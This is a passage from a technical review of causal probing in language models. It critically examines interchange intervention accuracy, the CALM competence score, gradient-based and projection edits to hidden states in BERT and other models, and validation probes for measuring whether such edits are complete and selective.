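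In every model, the probes were almost perfect from the earliest measurement, 1,000 steps into training, but the edits had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the edit's effect was within two standard deviations of a random vector's. Of the other five effects, four were in the wrong direction, all in the first 2,000 steps, and one was in the right direction but was gone by the next measurement. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance.

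Xun describes this as a lag, in which representations become readable first and causal later. The first half is well supported, but the second was not observed, because the effects in all six models were back within the range of random vectors by the end of training. In the two largest models, the measurement was also too noisy to detect an effect as large as the biggest one in the study.

The null result also does not extend to probe directions in general. Arora and colleagues got sizeable effects from probe directions in fully trained models of the same family. They used different tasks and searched for the best position in the sentence at each layer. They also set the hidden state's component in the probe's direction to its value in a contrasting sentence, whereas Xun added the same fixed amount to every state. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of that component had grown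 to 2.16 by the end of training, so adding 1 would often have been too little to reverse it. But Xun reports that effects stayed flat across the range of strengths tested, which makes strength alone an unlikely explanation. The task, the position and the type of edit could each still explain the difference.

### When does a model represent a property?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for saying that part of a model represents a property. The hidden state must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. The state must also be able to misrepresent the property of an input in a way that explains a wrong answer. For example, a thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a cold room misrepresents the temperature, which can explain why someone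 who relied on it dressed too lightly.

The first two conditions are well supported for the subject's number. Probes decode it from BERT's hidden states almost without error, and Lasri and colleagues' erasures lowered BERT's accuracy by about 30 points, while random erasures barely changed it. Xun's probe directions meet the first condition but have not yet met the second. Evidence that a model uses a property is easier to trust than evidence that it doesn't, because the property can survive an erasure in nonlinear form, in another word's hidden state or in a different encoding.

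A counterfactual or interchange intervention can test the third condition, but removal can't, because an erased state encodes no value, right or wrong. If the state for "The author near the senators" receives the number component from "The authors near the senators" and the model shifts towards "are", it is predicting the verb as if the subject were plural, although the subject in the text is singular. AlterRep's "inside" edit does the same for clause boundaries.

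It would be even better to find a model that misrepresents something without being edited. In the sentences that BERT got wrong before any edit, its hidden states may have wrongly encoded the verb as inside the clause, since editing them to encode the verb as outside reduced its errors. But with α = 4, the edit also quadruples any component that already has the right sign, so it could have worked by amplifying an encoding that was correct but too weak. Checking the probes' outputs on those sentences before the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

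A model that meets all three conditions for the subject's number may also meet them for the number of "keys", which the studies of agreement did not test.

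## Scoring a model against the graph

Davies and colleagues' framework, Competence-based Analysis of Language Models (CALM), combines task graphs with edits to hidden states. For each intervention, the graph gives the answer a competent model should produce. The experimenter makes the same intervention inside the model, and the competence score is the average agreement between the model's answers and the graph's.

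### Agreement under interventions

For a model M and a task graph G, Davies and colleagues define competence as

C(M | G) = E[ S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ) ]

Here x is an input, z is a choice of values for some or all of the properties, and E is the average over both. S measures how similar the two outputs are, from 0 to 1. If only one word is a correct answer, S can be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

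In "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", z could set the number of both nouns.

| "boy" | "keys" | Task graph | Model that follows the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | opens | opens |
| singular | plural | opens | open |
| plural | singular | open | opens |
| plural | plural | open | open |

The model agrees with the graph in two of the four rows, so it scores 0.5 if the four settings are equally likely. A model that follows the subject scores 1. If the experimenter instead drew the settings from an ordinary corpus, the score would just be the model's accuracy on that corpus.

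### Interchange intervention accuracy

The competence score adapts an earlier measure, interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it as the share of interchange interventions after which a network gives the same output as a causal model. The experimenter copies the value of a variable V from a source input s to a base input b, in both the network and the causal model:

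accuracy = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[ N(b, V from s) = H(b, V from s) ]

N is the network's output, H is the causal model's output, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

In their smallest example, a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It is right for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test it, take h₁ from the source (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and put it into the base (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. In the causal model both inputs are now 1, so the answer should be "true". But the network's sum is only 0.95, and it answers "false".

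With 16 pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 such tests. The network's output differs from the causal model's in six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 percent, although its ordinary accuracy is 100 percent. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one failed interchange, and this single update raised its interchange intervention accuracy to 100 percent while leaving all its ordinary answers unchanged.

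None of the four inputs produces the state (0.45, 0.5), so the failure could never occur in use, and one could object that the original network had nothing wrong with it. The measure shows that the causal model is an imperfect explanation of how the network works, which doesn't mean that the network will make mistakes.

In larger models, the result depends heavily on which variable the experimenter tests. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies the measure to GPT-2 on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. According to a published account of how it does this, some components suppress the giver's name, and others then copy the remaining name to the output. Interchanging the components that copy the name gave the predicted answer 99.5 percent of the time, compared with only 64.5 percent for the components that suppress the giver's name. A model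 evidently passes the test more easily when the variable is right next to the output, since whatever the model copies there tends to become the answer.

A single percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. An accuracy of 80 percent could come from failures scattered at random, or from a causal model that fits most kinds of sentence exactly but fails on one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for sets of inputs within which every interchange works.

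Even a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested networks on a logical formula that two algorithms can compute. In the second layer of a network trained to use one of them, a linear search for the variables gave perfect accuracy for that algorithm and about 65 percent for the other. A nonlinear search gave perfect accuracy for both. This supports Rozner and Shain's warning about flexible searches.

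CALM's probes are also nonlinear, but the danger is smaller because they are trained only to detect a property, not to produce the outputs that the graph predicts.

### Values without a source

In CALM, Davies and colleagues replaced interchanges with edits that set a property directly. These edits have no source to copy from, so the experimenter has to both find where the model encodes the property and work out how to change it.

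Davies and colleagues see an advantage in direct edits, which can produce combinations of values that no available input has. This matters to them because distribution shift often consists of new combinations, such as singular subjects followed by plural nouns when these were rare in the model's training data. The risk, as already mentioned, is that no real hidden state corresponds to the combination.

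Interchanges can also produce new combinations, such as the state (0.45, 0.5) in the small network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from each of two states on its edge can produce a state r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

An interchange can only set variables to values they take on actual inputs, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). CALM instead uses whatever value the probe accepts.

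### Moving a hidden state with a probe

Davies and colleagues developed gradient-based interventions to write a value into a hidden state. They borrowed the idea from Kos, Fischer and Song, who altered an image's compressed representation until the network that reconstructs images produced one from a different class. In a language model, the layers below the edit act as the compressor and the layers above it act as the reconstructor.

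The experimenter first trains a probe, g, to read the property Z from hidden states, and then keeps the probe fixed. The next step is to choose the desired value, z', and compute how the probe's error with respect to z' would change if each number in the hidden state rose slightly. Finally, the experimenter moves every number by a small amount, ε, in whichever direction reduces the error. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which researchers originally devised to make image classifiers fail:

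h' = h − ε · sgn( ∇ₕ L(g(h), z') )

L is the probe's error, and sgn replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same thing in many smaller steps of size α:

h ← Π[ h − α · sgn( ∇ₕ L(g(h), z') ) ]

After each step, Π pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from where it started.

Davies and colleagues print these formulas with plus signs instead of minus signs. A plus sign is correct for an untargeted attack, which aims only to make a classifier wrong and so increases its error on the true label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give both versions and subtract the gradient when the attack has a target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also explains that the sign reverses because a targeted attack has to reduce the classifier's error on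 the target label. Davies and colleagues describe their method as minimising the error for the target value, so the plus sign is probably a notation error. If their code contained the same error, the edits would have strengthened the properties they were supposed to remove.

The toy probe from the discussion of nullspace projection shows the difference. Its weights are (0.6, 0.8), and it classifies the state (2, 1) as plural because the weighted sum is 2. With singular as the target and ε = 0.1, the minus sign changes the state to (1.9, 0.9) and lowers the sum to 1.86. The plus sign changes the state to (2.1, 1.1) and raises the sum to 2.14, further from singular.

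A change from 2 to 1.86 is far too small to reverse the probe's answer, but real hidden states have many more numbers. Suppose a probe on one of BERT's 768-number states spreads its weight equally and its weight vector has length 1, as in the toy example. Moving every number by 0.1 can then change the sum by about 2.8, enough to turn 2 into −0.8.

Like the method of Tucker and colleagues, this one works with any probe that has a gradient, including probes that read several hidden states at once. It can therefore remove a relation between two words, which nullspace projection cannot do in this way. Tucker and colleagues set no limit on how far the hidden state could move. This method uses the bound ε to limit damage to other properties, though some damage can still occur.

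### BERT, RoBERTa and fourteen relations

Davies and colleagues tested CALM on BERT and RoBERTa, using 14 sets of fill-in sentences from the LAMA benchmark. Each set covers one relation in ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. In the "IsA" set, for example, "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light" has the answer "device". Other sets cover relations such as "PartOf", "UsedFor" and "AtLocation".

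Each set is a separate task, and in its graph only the task's own relation has an arrow into the answer. The other 13 relations are environmental. When BERT completes the sentence about the laser, its answer should depend on IsA but not on PartOf.

Each relation had its own probe, a small neural network trained to predict whether the relation held between two final-layer hidden states. One state came from the masked position and the other from a candidate word in the completed sentence. The examples without the relation used the answer to another sentence from the same set.

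They edited only the hidden state at the masked position in the final layer. The output step reads only that state, so the model could not later rebuild what the edit removed, something BERT had done in the experiments of Elazar and colleagues. Each edit set one of the 14 relations to "absent", written do(Z = 0).

Each edit was scored by comparing the model's k most probable words before and after it, counting only words that were the right answer to some sentence in the set. The k words should stay the same after an environmental edit and all change after the causal edit. If the top three words change from "device", "machine", "tool" to "device", "tool", "instrument", for example, two of the three have stayed the same.

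| k | Share of the words that stay | Agreement if the edit was environmental | Agreement if the edit was causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Davies and colleagues averaged the results over k from 1 to 10 and over ten runs, each with newly trained probes. Their main results use FGSM with ε = 0.1.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
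| Accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
| Competence | 0.381 | 0.334 |

Accuracy here is the share of sentences for which the right word was among the model's top k predictions, again averaged over k. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate overall, and BERT was more accurate on eight of the 14 tasks. But BERT had the higher competence score on 12 of the 14. According to Davies and colleagues, the two exceptions were "HasSubevent" and "MotivatedByGoal", where RoBERTa was also substantially more accurate.

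They then checked whether a larger advantage in competence on a task tended to come with a larger advantage in accuracy. The rank correlation across the 14 tasks was 0.508, with p = 0.064. If competence and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The 2023 version of the paper describes the result as near significance, while the later version gives the p-value without mentioning the threshold.

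### How the score adds up

Each sentence goes through one causal edit and 13 environmental ones, and every edit has the same weight. Let responsiveness, r, be the average share of top words that change after the causal edit, and let consistency, c, be the average share that stay after an environmental edit. Then

score = (r + 13c) / 14

The next table applies this to four imaginary models.

| Model | Responsiveness | Consistency | Score |
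|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answers only when it should | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Never changes its answers | 0 | 1 | 0.929 |
| Replaces 64 percent of its top words after every edit | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.380 |
| Replaces all its top words after every edit | 1 | 0 | 0.071 |

Davies and colleagues use the last model, which scores 0.071, as their baseline. They conclude that BERT and RoBERTa, which score well above this on every task, are much more competent than a model that doesn't distinguish causal from environmental properties. This conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the last three models in the table makes that distinction, yet their scores range from 0.071 to 0.929. One of them scores almost exactly the same as BERT.

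BERT's score of 0.381 means that r + 13c is about 5.33, so its consistency was between 33 percent, if it changed all its top words after the causal edit, and 41 percent, if it changed none. Either way, most of its top words changed when the experimenters edited relations that were supposed to be irrelevant. RoBERTa's consistency was between 28 and 36 percent.

The score of 0.381 doesn't establish whether BERT responded more strongly to the causal relation than to the others. It did if its responsiveness was above 64 percent, and it responded less strongly if that figure was lower.

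Under the current formula, a model that never changes its answers scores 0.5 with two properties and 0.99 with a hundred, so a researcher can raise its score by adding environmental properties to the list. Giving responsiveness and consistency equal weight would prevent this, and all three indiscriminate models would then score 0.5.

Even an equally weighted average of responsiveness and consistency would give the same score to a model that never changes its answer and a model that always does, though the two faults call for different checks. If responsiveness is low, the model may not use the causal property, or the edit may have failed to change it. If consistency is low, the model may rely on environmental properties, or the edits may have damaged something else. Researchers should therefore report the two figures separately for each task.

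The score also depends on the size of the edit, ε. Any model scores about 0.929 when ε is too small to change any answers, and the score falls towards 0.071 as ε becomes large enough to change them all. Davies and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, even random edits did considerable damage, and below 0.1, predictions changed for only a few test sentences. These are sensible reasons for choosing 0.1, but BERT's score of 0.381 applies only to that edit size and could have been very different at another.

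This also complicates the comparison with RoBERTa. If the numbers in one model's final hidden states are typically smaller than the other's, the same ε disturbs that model more. RoBERTa's lower score could mean that it relies more on irrelevant relations, or only that a change of 0.1 has a larger effect in RoBERTa. Reporting both quantities over a range of edit sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

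The restriction to known answers creates another baseline problem. If a task has 50 possible answers, two random selections of k words share k/50 of their words on average, or 11 percent when averaged over k from 1 to 10. A model that picked its words at random after every edit would therefore score about 0.17, more than twice the published baseline. This random score is higher for tasks with fewer possible answers, so raw scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

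### Removing what was already absent

A more basic problem is that the environmental edits can leave the task graph unchanged. In the IsA sentences, the graph sets PartOf and all the other environmental relations to 0 from the start. Setting PartOf to 0 is therefore like making "keys" plural in a sentence where it is already plural. Davies and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such an intervention has no effect in the graph.

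An edit still changes the model's hidden state when the probe already reports the target value, because FGSM moves every number in the state by the full ε unless that number's gradient is exactly zero. Thirteen of the 14 edits therefore disturb the hidden state to remove something that, according to the graph, isn't there. If the answer changes, the cause may be the disturbance rather than PartOf.

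Removing a part-whole association would be a fair test if the model wrongly encoded one when reading about lasers and it influenced the answer. To find out, the experimenter would have to check the PartOf probe's output from before the edit. A second control would apply random edits of the same size and measure how many of the top words remain. Setting PartOf to "present" in an IsA sentence would also be informative, since a model that confuses the two relations should then shift towards words for wholes, such as "printer".

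For every relation, the probe's training examples without that relation contained a word that didn't belong in the sentence. A probe could therefore succeed by learning whether the word suits the blank, without detecting which relation connects them. If the PartOf probe had learned this, using it to remove PartOf from an IsA sentence would push the hidden state away from the word that fits. That would reduce consistency even in a perfectly competent model. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

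Editing only the final layer has the opposite effect, because it can hide a reliance on environmental properties. Suppose a model uses the grammatical number of "keys" in its middle layers to choose "open". It has made its choice by the final layer, so removing the number of "keys" there may change nothing. The model would appear consistent even though it had followed the wrong noun. Lasri and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, which had stopped using the subject's number from the subject's own position by the ninth layer. A fair test would edit several layers, even though the model can then rebuild what an edit removes.

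### Competent and wrong

Davies and colleagues score a model by comparing its answers before and after an edit, without checking whether either set contains the right word. A model that completed the laser sentence with "vegetable", switched to other words when IsA was removed, and kept "vegetable" after every other edit could get a perfect score. In their word-problem experiments, Stolfo and colleagues also counted changes in prediction, which doesn't show whether the predictions are correct, so they measured accuracy separately.

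The competence score ignores the labels, which Davies and colleagues see as a possible advantage because the score might help to compare models on tasks for which nobody has the right answers. Their evidence is the correlation of 0.508, which isn't built into the score, since the score doesn't use the labels. But the models' confidence could also explain the correlation. If a model gives its top words much higher probabilities than the rest, a small edit is less likely to displace them, and for 13 of the 14 edits, keeping the same words raises the model's score. A model may also be more confident on tasks it does well. One way to test this explanation would be to compare models with similar confidence.

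The labels are missing partly because no single word is correct after the causal edit. Once "A laser is a [MASK]" no longer expresses a relation between a thing and its category, the experimenters accept any word that wasn't in the original top k. The graph only sorts the relations into one that should matter and 13 that shouldn't. The general definition of competence is stricter because it compares the model's answer with a specific answer from the graph, as in the table for verb agreement.

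Davies and colleagues also use the scores to explain an earlier finding that BERT names categories much less accurately when "an apple is a [MASK]" becomes "apples are [MASK]s". In their view, BERT is partly competent but also relies on irrelevant associations, so it fails when a change in wording breaks those associations. This is plausible, but grammatical number was not among the 14 properties. Testing the explanation would require editing number itself and checking whether BERT's choice of category changed.

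### Declaring answers instead of an algorithm

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the causal model's output after an intervention, not its variables or arrows. The competence score's formula likewise uses only the graph's answers.

The graph's structure affects the score only through the answers it determines, so two graphs that give the same answers under the tested interventions will receive the same score. For verb agreement, one graph might have an arrow straight from the subject's number to the verb, while another might include an intermediate step that works out the number of the whole phrase "the boy with the keys". Changing the subject's number has the same result in both, so only an edit to the intermediate step could show which graph describes the model better.

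Muratore and Mathis conclude that researchers can skip the algorithm and state the expected answers directly. They call such a statement a semantic program. It consists of a list of the answers a variable can produce and a rule for which of them should follow from an interchange.

In one example, the base is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with the options labelled X, C, P and A. "Brown" is the second option, so the right answer is C. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the list of answers is the four labels. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. The four probabilities add up to 0.85, and C's share of that total is about 0.82. The source is another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, where the model chooses the fourth. The rule is that the base should take on the source's position, so after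 the interchange the model should answer A, the fourth label in the base.

The method then searches for a small set of directions in the hidden state that makes interchanges follow the rule. The search resembles DAS, but its targets come from the model's own answers to the source questions, so Muratore and Mathis don't need correct answers or a list of matched question pairs.

On a benchmark for locating causal variables, the method matched or beat the published DAS results in most comparisons at the best layer. Part of its advantage came from more data and longer training, and the two methods performed about the same when those were held equal. At one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the method scored 90.8 percent with randomly paired questions, compared with 91.4 percent for training on matched pairs with known answers. It did worse than DAS on a test of facts about entities, where the model's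 probabilities were spread over many answers.

The difference between the model's answers and the right ones is clearest in Muratore and Mathis's experiment on school science questions. Gemma-2-2B answered about 80 percent of the training questions correctly. In 111 test pairs, it got the source question wrong, so a faithful interchange should have carried over the wrong choice. This happened in 85.9 percent of these pairs after training on the model's own probabilities, and in 72.1 percent after training on the correct answers. But training on the correct answers did slightly better, with 71.5 percent against 70.0, when outputs were scored against the correct answers on pairs where the model had answered correctly.

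The method can therefore help find where a model encodes its choice, but it can't measure competence by itself. A model that always picked the second option could follow a semantic program perfectly. To measure competence, a researcher would still need a task graph or another source of correct answers, and a list of properties that shouldn't affect the answer.

The method could still help with CALM's hardest step, setting a value without a source. Muratore and Mathis trained a second component that takes a requested answer and calculates the edit. They limited the edit's size based on how far interchanges move the hidden state at the same place. Unlike a fixed ε, this limit ties the edit to changes that real inputs produce. On new multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time.

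The success rate fell to 63.7 percent when the variable was whether an addition involves carrying a digit, though interchanges from real examples succeeded only 50.8 percent of the time, which is about chance. Carrying also shows a limit of declaring the answers, because the researcher has to solve the problem first to list the sums with and without the carry. Muratore and Mathis add that more than one set of directions may follow the program, and that an edit can produce the right output through a mechanism unrelated to the variable.

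## Checking that an intervention does what it claims

An experimenter who edits a hidden state to make "boy" plural assumes that the edit changes the subject's number completely and changes nothing else. If either assumption is wrong, the model's response may have little to do with the subject's number, and a competence score based on that response will be wrong too. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that such an edit is likely to change other properties as well, because the probe that guides it tends to use more than the property it was trained to detect.

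### Probes that use correlated features

Researchers already knew that a probe will use correlated features if they make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved that it can use them even when they bring no gain in accuracy. Their lemma has four main conditions:

- The hidden state keeps the features of the property and the features of the model's main task in separate dimensions.
- The property's own features are enough for a linear probe to read it perfectly.
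- In the hardest cases, the ones closest to that ideal probe's boundary, the main-task features also predict the property.
- Training maximises the probe's margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the main-task features. The fourth condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because ordinary logistic training on separable data approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.

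Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who wants to erase gender from a model that predicts people's professions. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for profession, and the training data contain four people.

| Person | Hidden state | Distance from the boundary, probe using gender | Distance from the boundary, probe using both |
|---|---|---|---|
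| Female teacher | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female engineer | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male teacher | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

The first probe uses only the first number, and the second adds the two numbers together. Both classify everyone's gender correctly, but the second has a margin of 1.41 instead of 1, so training will produce the second. This happens even though gender and profession are uncorrelated in this group, which has one person of each kind. Having a female teacher and a male engineer as the two hardest cases is enough to cause it.

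Nullspace projection with the second probe damages the profession feature. It moves a new female teacher from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and the male teacher from (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). A classifier that reads profession from the second number gave both teachers the same label before the edit, but now it labels the woman an engineer. Kumar and colleagues prove that further projections can't repair this kind of damage, and that enough of them can shrink the whole state to zero.

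They also tested for the problem on real text with RoBERTa. They first trained classifiers only on examples where a property had a single value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Erasing the property should not have changed their accuracy. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

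Stopping the erasure early doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic task where the two labels agreed in 80 percent of examples, and started with a classifier that didn't depend on the property to be removed. By the time the classifier's accuracy started to fall, the erasure had made it depend on that property, and changing the property in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points.

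This undermines the main inference of amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses a word's part of speech because erasing it made BERT's predictions worse, but the same reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion about every one of these clean classifiers. Their control, which removes random directions, doesn't answer the objection, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap with the main-task features as much as a direction from a probe that has learned to use them.

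Better erasure methods can reduce the damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) recommend mean projection or LEACE instead of nullspace projection, which they criticise for making random changes to the hidden state. Mean projection removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. In the example above, the averages are (2, 0) for women and (−2, 0) for men, so it would erase gender and leave profession intact. But if most of the women were teachers, the averages would also differ in profession, and mean projection would remove some of the profession information too.

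### A second set of probes

Canby and colleagues accept that interventions can go wrong and propose measuring how badly. They object that earlier critics examined only linear erasure, and mostly tested whether a model could be retrained to use the erased property, whereas causal probing involves no retraining. The first objection is fair, since nobody had tested counterfactual edits in the same way. The second doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen.

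They solved this by training validation probes, which take no part in the edit and only read the hidden state before and after it. For sentences like "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", one validation probe reads the number of the subject and another reads the number of the noun before the verb. They trained the validation probes on 40 percent of a large set of Wikipedia sentences and the probes that guide the edits on another 40 percent, and kept the rest for testing.

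In ordinary text, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of a second noun. In the test sentences that had a second noun, it was plural after about 29 percent of plural subjects but only 14 percent of singular ones. Canby and colleagues therefore chose training sentences for the validation probes so that the two grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the editing probes because a typical study would do the same and they wanted to see the consequences.

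Completeness measures how close the validation probe's reading is to the intended one. For a counterfactual intervention it is

c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's distribution over the property's values after the edit and P* puts all the probability on the new value. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after do(Z = plural), completeness is 0.9.

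After a removal intervention, the probe should give every value the same probability. With k possible values, completeness is

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, uniform)

The fraction scales completeness so that the worst possible score is 0. If the probe still assigns "plural" a probability of 0.8 after an erasure, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity compares the readings of another property before and after the edit:

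s = 1 − δ(P̂ⱼ, Pⱼ) / m

Here Pⱼ is the original reading and m is the largest distance it could have moved. Suppose the probe for "keys" gives "plural" 0.8 before an edit to the subject and 0.4 afterwards. The distance is 0.4 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (c) and selectivity (s), 2cs / (c + s). An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability close to zero despite its perfect selectivity.

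### How six methods did on BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six methods for editing the subject's number at the masked position. Each method has a setting that controls its strength. The table gives the final-layer results from their February 2025 preprint, at the setting with the highest reliability for each method. RLACE, another linear erasure method, searches for the subspace whose removal most reduces a linear probe's performance. AutoAttack combines several gradient-based and search-based attacks.

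| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| Nullspace projection | linear, removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
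| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

For AlterRep, the formula gives 2 × 1.000 × 0.716 / 1.716 = 0.835. AlterRep was the best of the six methods, but it still noticeably changed the reading of a property it was supposed to leave alone. The gradient methods changed that property much more, and the erasure methods left much of the subject's number readable.

All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep led only in the last three. PGD and FGSM gave the best results at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output, where a linear step chooses the word. In the published version of December 2025, they make the stronger claim that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable", so AlterRep's lead in the last layers may not be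 a stable result.

A validation probe can miss the same things as the probe that guided the edit. An edit that causes errors in one classifier will often cause them in another trained on similar data, so the gradient methods' edits could appear more complete than they are. Even a validation probe trained on balanced data can be wrong, as the four-person example shows. The model's behaviour provides a separate check. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb in 98.6 percent of the test sentences. At most of the edit strengths tested, AlterRep reduced this almost to zero, so it changed something that BERT's output depends on. More complete edits generally changed the output more.

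But the gradient methods changed the output most at strengths above their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. An experimenter who picks the strength that changes the output most will therefore tend to pick one that damages other properties.

### A state with no number

AlterRep and nullspace projection used the same classifiers in this experiment, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.000 and nullspace projection's was 0.331. Canby and colleagues think the gap comes from the idea of removal itself. Setting the subject's number to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but removing the number corresponds to no real text, because English has no version of "boy" without a number. A validation probe is therefore never trained on such states, and no real example shows what it should output for them.

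This is a good reason to prefer counterfactual edits, but there may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. AlterRep was most reliable with α = 0.1, which gives each component the desired sign but only a tenth of its original size. For the toy state (2, 1) from the discussion of nullspace projection, erasure gives (0.8, −0.6) and AlterRep at this strength gives a nearby point, (0.68, −0.76). If the two are also close in BERT, a small change moved the validation probe from uncertainty to complete confidence, so the probe must be very sensitive to small differences. The low completeness of erasure could then come from slight traces of number that the linear projections missed. Canby and colleagues' results with linear validation probes support this explanation, since the erasure methods scored as more complete under those probes.

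The claim that no sentence lacks a number also has near exceptions. For example, "The sheep [MASK] the gate" fits both "opens" and "open". The hidden state for such a sentence still contains some information about number, but it should favour neither singular nor plural, just as an erased state should. Researchers could use these sentences to test whether validation probes assign equal probability to singular and plural when they should.

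### Collateral damage and the competence scores

Davies and colleagues scored BERT and RoBERTa using FGSM at the final layer with a bound of 0.1. In Canby and colleagues' experiment, FGSM at the final layer had a selectivity of only 0.399 at a bound of 0.112. If it did similar damage in the competence study, many of BERT's top words would have changed after edits to irrelevant relations even if BERT never used those relations. Collateral damage could therefore explain part of BERT's low consistency of 33 to 41 percent.

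The size of that part is unknown. One study edited the subject's number, and the other edited 14 relations between words, using probes that take two hidden states as input. The percentages are similar only by coincidence, because selectivity measures how much a probe's output changes, while consistency counts the words that stay in the top ten. Davies and colleagues would need validation probes for the 14 relations they edited to separate the model's mistakes from the method's.

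The agreement experiment helps with the puzzle about the plus sign in the FGSM formula. The paper by Canby and colleagues, which shares an author with the competence study, prints the same sign, and its edits had a completeness of 0.892. Edits that strengthened the original value would have scored close to zero, so the code must have moved the states in the right direction.

An easier check is to make a random edit of the same length and see whether it has the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) did this in a study of seven current models with up to about 27 billion parameters. In one test, adding a vector for "Chinese rather than English" to the hidden states of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4 percent of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random vector of equal length. In the opposite direction, the language vector reduced the share of Chinese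 characters from 89.0 percent to 0.1 percent, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6 percent.

The language vector evidently had an effect that a general disturbance doesn't. This doesn't show that the vector is selective, because a vector can have a specific effect on the output language and still change other properties. In the same study, strong edits to late layers often made the models repeat themselves.

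### Defining an edit by its output

If a probe's mistakes can spoil an edit, one solution is to do without a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, introduced a method called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention, or HDMI, which uses the model's own output step instead. To change a subject from singular to plural, it moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases

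score of "open" − score of "opens"

These are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. At the final layer the direction is very simple. The output step has a vector for each word, and each step of HDMI is

h ← h + α (w_open − w_opens)

Subtracting the second vector matters because, if the two words' vectors point in similar directions, an edit that only raises the score of "open" can raise the score of "opens" even more. In a test on Llama-3-8B, leaving out the subtraction reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 but hardly affected selectivity.

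Khorasani and colleagues used validation probes like those of Canby and colleagues to compare HDMI with older methods on the same type of agreement sentences. They edited the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and of the much smaller Pythia-70M.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
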